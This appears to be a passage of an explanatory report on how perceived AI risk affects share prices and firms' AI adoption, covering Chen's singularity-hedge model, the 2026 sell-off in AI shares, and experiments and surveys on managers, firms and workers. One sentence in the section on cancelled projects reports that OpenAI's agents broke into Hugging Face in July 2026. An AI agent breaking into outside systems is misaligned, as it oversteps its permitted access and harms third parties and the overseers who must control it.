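Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave AI agents an outline and a set of tests, and they wrote most of the paper, including the model and the calculations. He chose the best of five drafts, let the agents keep revising it, and corrected a few errors by hand. He acknowledges that one formal result, about when people would want to block AI, is wrong as stated because it doesn't handle extinction properly. His warning doesn't apply to the share prices discussed here, but it is a reason to check the numbers.

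In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can do. When one happens, the economy's total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it is cut in half, so she consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. With the investor's risk aversion set at 4, her lower consumption makes an extra dollar worth about three times as much to her as before. AI shares pay out the most when she needs money the most, so she will pay a high price for them in advance.

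An investor can't insure herself completely, because much of the future profit will go to founders, early backers and companies that don't exist yet. If she could buy a stake in all of that profit, most of the extra demand for listed AI shares would disappear.

The table shows how many years' worth of dividends investors would pay for each kind of share.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ÷ other |
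|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

These figures come from a step-by-step calculation that follows the economy through repeated singularities. The paper's simpler formula assumes that AI shares are just as good a hedge after one singularity as before it, even though AI companies would by then be a much larger part of the economy and have less room to grow. In the fourth row, that formula would value AI shares at about 76 years of dividends instead of 26.5.

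The risk of extinction makes AI shares a weaker hedge, because a payout is useless if nobody survives to collect it. If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the shares can help the investor in only 80% of singularities. The risk also hurts AI shares more than other shares, because much more of an AI share's value depends on what happens after a singularity. The earlier comparison of an Anthropic share with a government bond left out this connection.

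High prices for AI shares could therefore reflect fear as well as optimism, but the fear would be of losing income, not of dying. If people expected generous government support after losing their jobs, they would have less need for AI shares as a hedge, so the shares should be worth less.

The model shows only that this motive could be important. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster growth in profits explains part of that. To test the idea, researchers would need to know who buys AI shares. If claims handlers and programmers bought more of them than equally wealthy people with safer jobs, that would strengthen the case for hedging.

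### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors may already have reacted this year to a frightening story about jobs. In February, a widely read essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, imagined a collapse in consumer spending like the one in the layoff trap. According to the Mercatus Center interview, the stock market fell around the same time, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin wasn't convinced by the story, but he thought the episode showed how far ahead investors look.

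The autumn fall was larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reports. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

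Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November drop to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The article does not list fear of catastrophe among the causes.

The timing also makes fear of extinction an unlikely cause of the fall in share prices. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the public argument about extinction came in early September, and the Nasdaq reached its record about a month later. Investors had time to hear the warnings and evidently kept buying. Anthropic's share sale then succeeded while prices were falling.

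On 5 November, the day of the big drop, METR published its evidence that AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. The news could have encouraged investors who wanted faster progress and alarmed those who feared it. One day's prices can't show which reaction was stronger, or whether many investors noticed the news.

The fall could reflect fear of extinction. In Chen's model, if the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 20% lowers the price of AI shares by 23% and that of other shares by 10%. Such a fear would therefore produce roughly this pattern, a steep fall concentrated in AI shares, but so would an ordinary worry that data centres won't earn back their cost. Real interest rates would help distinguish the two explanations, because fear of extinction should raise rates, while disappointment about AI's profits and growth should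 lower them.

Fear of catastrophe could also have affected prices indirectly. Voters who are afraid of AI may elect politicians who restrict it, which would lose investors money even if they thought the danger was imaginary. The reported worry about data centres after the midterms might partly reflect this fear, although people also oppose data centres because they are noisy and use a lot of electricity and water.

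## Whether perceived risk changes AI adoption and company spending

An investor who becomes afraid of AI can sell shares in seconds, but a company that uses AI takes longer to decide which software to buy, how much to spend on it and how many tasks to give it. Fear could affect any of these decisions, though companies also have many other reasons to buy or avoid AI.

### What a convincing test needs

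Firms that worry more about AI may use it less for reasons unrelated to the worry. Roofing firms, for example, might worry about AI more than insurers do and use it less simply because a chatbot can't repair a roof. To test whether perceived risk itself reduces adoption, researchers need something that changes how dangerous AI seems to a firm without changing how useful the firm expects it to be. They also need a record of what the firm did next, such as an invoice or a cancelled contract.

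A randomised experiment could meet both needs, for example by telling half of a large group of insurers about a real danger and tracking what every insurer spent on AI software over the next year. The reason for any difference might still be unclear. Managers who learn that AI could harm society might expect new laws and cut spending only because those laws would cost them money.

Surveys that ask firms why they don't use AI provide the weakest evidence on whether perceived risk changes adoption, because they don't vary the risk and nobody checks the answers. Comparisons between worried and unworried people at least measure how much each group uses AI. Experiments on managers can establish a cause, but they mostly measure what managers plan to do. One experiment on freelance workers randomly varied a risk and recorded what the workers did, but the risk was to their own reputations.

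### Why firms say they don't use AI

In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector. Older figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function.

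That winter the bureau also asked businesses why they weren't using AI. About 117,000 businesses took part (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*), but the response rate was only around 10%. A sample this large leaves little random error, but the results could still be biased if firms that distrust AI were more or less willing than others to answer questions about it.

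The European Central Bank (ECB) put a similar question to firms in 12 euro-area countries in December 2025. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed about 6,000 responses. Around 70% of the firms used AI, a much higher share than in the US survey, probably in part because the ECB counted even very infrequent use. Only 7% called their use significant. The table shows why the others didn't use AI, or didn't use it more.

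| Reason | All firms | Fewer than 250 employees | 250 employees or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Incompatible with existing systems | 19% | 17% | 23% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 16% | 20% | 8% |

A further 13% of firms distrusted AI's results, and 9% thought it would cost more than it was worth.

The 19% who named data, privacy and ethics may have had very different concerns. A firm worried about leaking customer records would give this answer, and so would one that objects to AI on principle. Neither job losses nor catastrophe appears among the reasons in the results.

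It is also unclear whether these concerns hold firms back. Large firms cite them more often than small ones, yet 87% of large firms use AI, compared with 60% of firms with fewer than ten employees. Firms in computing, communications and research are the most likely to cite ethical concerns (26%) and distrust (23%), but their sector also has the highest share of significant AI users. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these firms are more aware of the problems because they have more experience with AI. If so, the concern is partly a result of adoption rather than a barrier to it.

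Comparing countries also gives little sign that ethical and privacy concerns hold back AI adoption. These concerns were cited by 16% of firms in Italy and Ireland, where the fewest firms use AI, and by 18% in the countries where the most do. Lack of skills was the leading reason for not using AI in every country. A firm that cites ethics could still start using AI as soon as it hires someone with the skills.

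Workers cite moral and security worries much more often than firms do. In *Why your employees aren't using AI*, the technology reporter Jones (2026) describes Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who didn't use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Some also feared that AI would replace them. Workers can refuse to use AI for personal reasons that a finance director wouldn't give when answering a survey for the company. But non-users may give a principled reason rather than admit that they haven't learned to use the software.

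### Telling managers about the law

The best-known experiment on managers tested legal risk. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a thousand US managers and randomly assigned them to read different information about AI regulation. One group read about a possible general law on AI, and another about the agency that regulates their industry. A third was reminded that laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI, and a fourth read about data privacy law. A control group read none of this.

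The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, and the average was about 3.4. The researchers' own account, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four kinds of information lowered the number. The reminder about existing law is the most revealing because it didn't change the managers' legal position, so thinking about the risk was enough to reduce how much adoption they said they planned.

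All four versions of the information also made the managers consider AI safety more important, but none had this effect for layoffs. Some firms want the savings from layoffs. In the ECB survey, 21% of venture-capital-backed firms that used AI gave lower personnel costs as a reason for using it.

The managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. Across all groups, the average manager gave about 15% to developing an AI strategy, 16% to training staff and 15% to buying AI products. Three of the four kinds of information raised the share for strategy by two to three percentage points, mostly by reducing the shares for training and purchases. The managers also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical staff.

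It is doubtful whether these changes would make anyone safer. A better strategy might stop an insurer from using AI to reject claims unfairly, but claims handlers with less training might miss more of the AI's mistakes. The exercise also couldn't show whether total spending would fall, because managers only chose how to divide a fixed sum.

The effects on adoption were stronger at smaller firms, which find it harder to afford lawyers. Managers in health care and retail became more concerned about ethics and less keen to adopt AI, but those in the car and transport industries did not. The researchers acknowledge that all of these results are about intentions. The study first appeared in 2022, when far fewer managers had used AI themselves. A manager who now relies on it every day might pay less attention to a paragraph about the law.

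Most importantly, the experiment concerned a risk to the firm, so even a manager who didn't care about the public would have good reason to hesitate after reading that the firm could be sued.

### Telling firms about their rivals

Fear of falling behind could lead firms to use AI more. The ECB has found that firms tend to use AI more intensively when they see similar firms investing in it, and describes peer pressure as a key driver. But firms that use AI heavily may be quicker to notice that others do, so this pattern doesn't show which came first.

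Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment within the ECB's survey in late 2025. They asked 3,316 firms to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then gave the true figures to a randomly chosen half of the firms. On average, firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points.

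The firms that learned the truth planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. For a firm investing €1 million, that is an extra €18,000. The increase came from news about domestic firms. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic rivals to invest in AI, it raised the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no clear effect.

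A firm that hears about its rivals' investment may conclude that AI is profitable, so fear may not fully explain its response. However, Baumann and colleagues found that beliefs about domestic firms had a stronger effect in markets with more competition, which suggests that firms were partly worried about losing customers.

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) gives less support to this view. It reports a similar experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. Learning how many competitors used AI and robots raised the share of firms planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to use AI. The effect on robots appeared larger in markets with less competition, although that difference could be due to chance.

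The trials' results on AI may differ because they measured different things. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI, and so many already planned to that there was little room for an increase. The ECB's firms said how much they would spend on it. Cullen and colleagues also say that their trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. They cite a German trial by Menkhoff in which information raised firms' adoption of AI. Those firms learned about AI's productivity gains as well as how many other firms used it, so the trial tested the effect of expected benefits as much as that of competition.

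Legal warnings reduced planned adoption, while in the largest trial, news about rivals increased planned spending. The sizes of these effects can't be compared because one experiment counted business processes and the other measured shares of investment. None of these experiments gave the same firm both messages, although an executive might easily see both kinds of news on the same day.

Companies' plans to use AI now predict their actual use better than they used to. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% later reported using it.

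But an accurate total can hide many mistakes that cancel out. If 100 firms that planned to use AI didn't, and 100 that had no such plans did, the forecast would look perfect. Plans that people change right after reading a single fact in a survey may also be less firm than plans that have been through a budget meeting. Cullen and colleagues hope to use tax and customs records to check whether the Italian firms went on to buy from companies that sell robots, which would bring their experiment much closer to the ideal test.

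### Do people who fear for society use AI less?

The experiments above tested risks to the firm. The most detailed evidence on worries about society comes from individuals. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) used a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024 to examine whether concern about AI's wider effects helps explain why women use it less than men.

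The table shows the share of people in the 2024 survey who used generative AI, such as chatbots, at least once a week for personal purposes.

| Concern about AI | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, worried or not | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| A big risk to society | 15.2% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
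| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% |

Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that the gap in AI use between men and women is much wider among people who worry about AI's effects on mental health. It is 19.5 percentage points in this table (16.8 in their main text), compared with 5.7 for everyone. The gap is wider because men with this worry used AI far more than other men, while women with this worry used it almost as often as women in general. Perhaps heavy users had seen more of the harm, or the men who named this worry were younger.

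Concerns about job losses and privacy fit somewhat better with the idea that worry discourages use. Women with either concern were about three percentage points less likely than women in general to use AI every week. Men worried about job losses were less than two points below other men, and men worried about privacy were no less likely to use it. People who saw AI as a big risk to society used it as often as everybody else. Only 232 people held that view, so the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower, but a large effect is unlikely.

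Stephany and Duszynski also used statistical models to predict who would be a frequent AI user. Among adults aged 18 to 35, concern about society was the second most useful predictor for women but only the fifth for men. Even with all the information, the models were not very accurate. Given one frequent user and one person who wasn't, they would pick out the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

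The researchers also matched people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 survey. Among young adults, greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a rise in women's AI use from 14% to 34%. The rise for men, from 22% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Because each survey covered different people, the comparison can't show that anyone became more optimistic and then started using AI. Using a helpful chatbot may also make people more optimistic about the technology.

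The survey relies on people's own reports of how often they use AI, and it dates from a time when far fewer people used it weekly than now. Personal use also doesn't reliably predict what a company will buy. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who fear AI avoid it. Many of the chief executives in the Yale poll likewise saw both danger and commercial promise in AI.

### When an employer can see who relies on AI

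An experiment on the freelance website Upwork shows more clearly that a perceived risk can change what people do. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American workers to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear", "boat" and "oven". Workers chose a category, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score their work, and about 30% of the workers would get another job at double the pay.

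Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The AI was equally good in both cases, and all the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time.

Workers switched answers in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was hidden and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when reliance was visible, or between one and two more mistakes per 50 images. These workers therefore hurt their chances of being rehired by trying to look less dependent on AI. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate.

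To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose which of their qualities the firm would praise in public feedback on their profiles. When workers believed the feedback would also reveal how much they used AI, the share who wanted praise for confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They apparently feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

The fear had some basis. When Almog later asked some of the workers to score one another, they marked people down for using AI, even though their own pay depended on choosing accurate partners. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their good record didn't reduce the problem.

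Of the evidence here, Almog's experiment comes closest to a convincing test of whether perceived risk changes AI adoption. It varied the risk at random, kept the AI's usefulness the same and recorded real decisions. But the risk was to workers' image, and they were doing a half-hour job for strangers. The effect could reverse at a company that promotes people for using AI, because workers there would want their managers to see them using it.

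Interviews suggest that similar fears exist in professions where mistakes are more serious. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people with experience of medicine, law, journalism or public services. One said it was "now a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another said a person's mistake is easier to explain than an algorithm's. A third had seen doctors become more willing to try AI after their hospital introduced a secure version. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but the hospital example suggests that an employer can reduce some of the risk its staff perceive.

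A company's decision to adopt AI is therefore partly separate from its employees' decisions to use it. An insurer can pay for an AI system that its claims handlers ignore, and employees can use AI that their company hasn't adopted. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of US firms last winter, while only 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. A firm that avoids AI because of the risks may have staff who use it anyway.

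### Spending, cancelled projects and the incidents of 2026

Much less evidence links perceived risk to company spending. Companies that discuss AI in their annual reports tend to invest more the following year, but that result concerns their use of AI rather than the risks they perceive.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, searched 2.87 million patents held by listed Chinese companies for AI designed to work with people and to be fair, safe and easy to explain. Companies might spend money on such AI in response to risk. Between 2015 and 2023, companies with more of these inventions had steadier share prices, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Investors may like this kind of AI, or stable, well-run companies may be more likely to develop it. The study doesn't show that executives funded the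 inventions because they were worried about risk.

Cancelled projects offer more direct evidence, but each is a single case. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to lay off 45 employees because it was introducing an AI system to answer calls. It reversed the decision a month later and admitted that it hadn't fully considered the effects on the business. Liu and colleagues report that the attempt reduced customer satisfaction, damaged the bank's reputation and raised its costs. Like Facebook with face recognition, the bank reversed its decision after its own business had been harmed. OpenAI briefly paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it too was responding to damage already done, and it had a security hole to close.

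It is harder to tell how the companies that buy AI reacted to that year's incidents. The Census Bureau's figures end in May, before the break-in. In the Conference Board's autumn poll, chief executives' worries about AI and cybersecurity had risen sharply in three months, but most kept their spending plans. Those plans covered all capital spending, so a company could have moved money from new AI tools to computer security without changing the total. The poll is therefore some evidence that companies were not generally cutting investment, though it shows very little about their AI budgets.

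### The missing test of extinction risk

None of these studies isolates the effect of extinction risk on a firm's decision. The managers read about legal risk, the European firms learned about competitors, and the Upwork workers were protecting their image. In each case, the person or firm making the decision would bear the consequences. Extinction is different because almost all of the harm would fall on others, and an insurer that decided not to buy claims software would do almost nothing to prevent it.

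Researchers could run such a test on ordinary firms by offering three randomly chosen groups a discount on a real AI subscription. The first group would receive only the offer. The second would also read experts' warnings about extinction, and the third would read the same warnings along with good evidence that no new laws were likely. If only the second group bought less than the first, fear of regulation would probably explain it. If the third group also bought less, managers would probably be responding to something other than the prospect of new laws, perhaps the danger itself.

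If 20% of firms would normally accept the offer, an experiment with about 900 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. The ECB's trial was larger overall. A more serious difficulty than recruiting enough firms is that a warning about extinction also implies that AI is extremely powerful. Some managers might conclude that it would be useful to their business and buy more of it, as critics who call such warnings a sales pitch would expect. Researchers would have to ask managers how useful they thought the software was, as well as how dangerous.

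The same method wouldn't work for the companies that build the most advanced AI, whose decisions affect the risk far more. There are too few of them to divide into groups, and their leaders have already heard the warnings.
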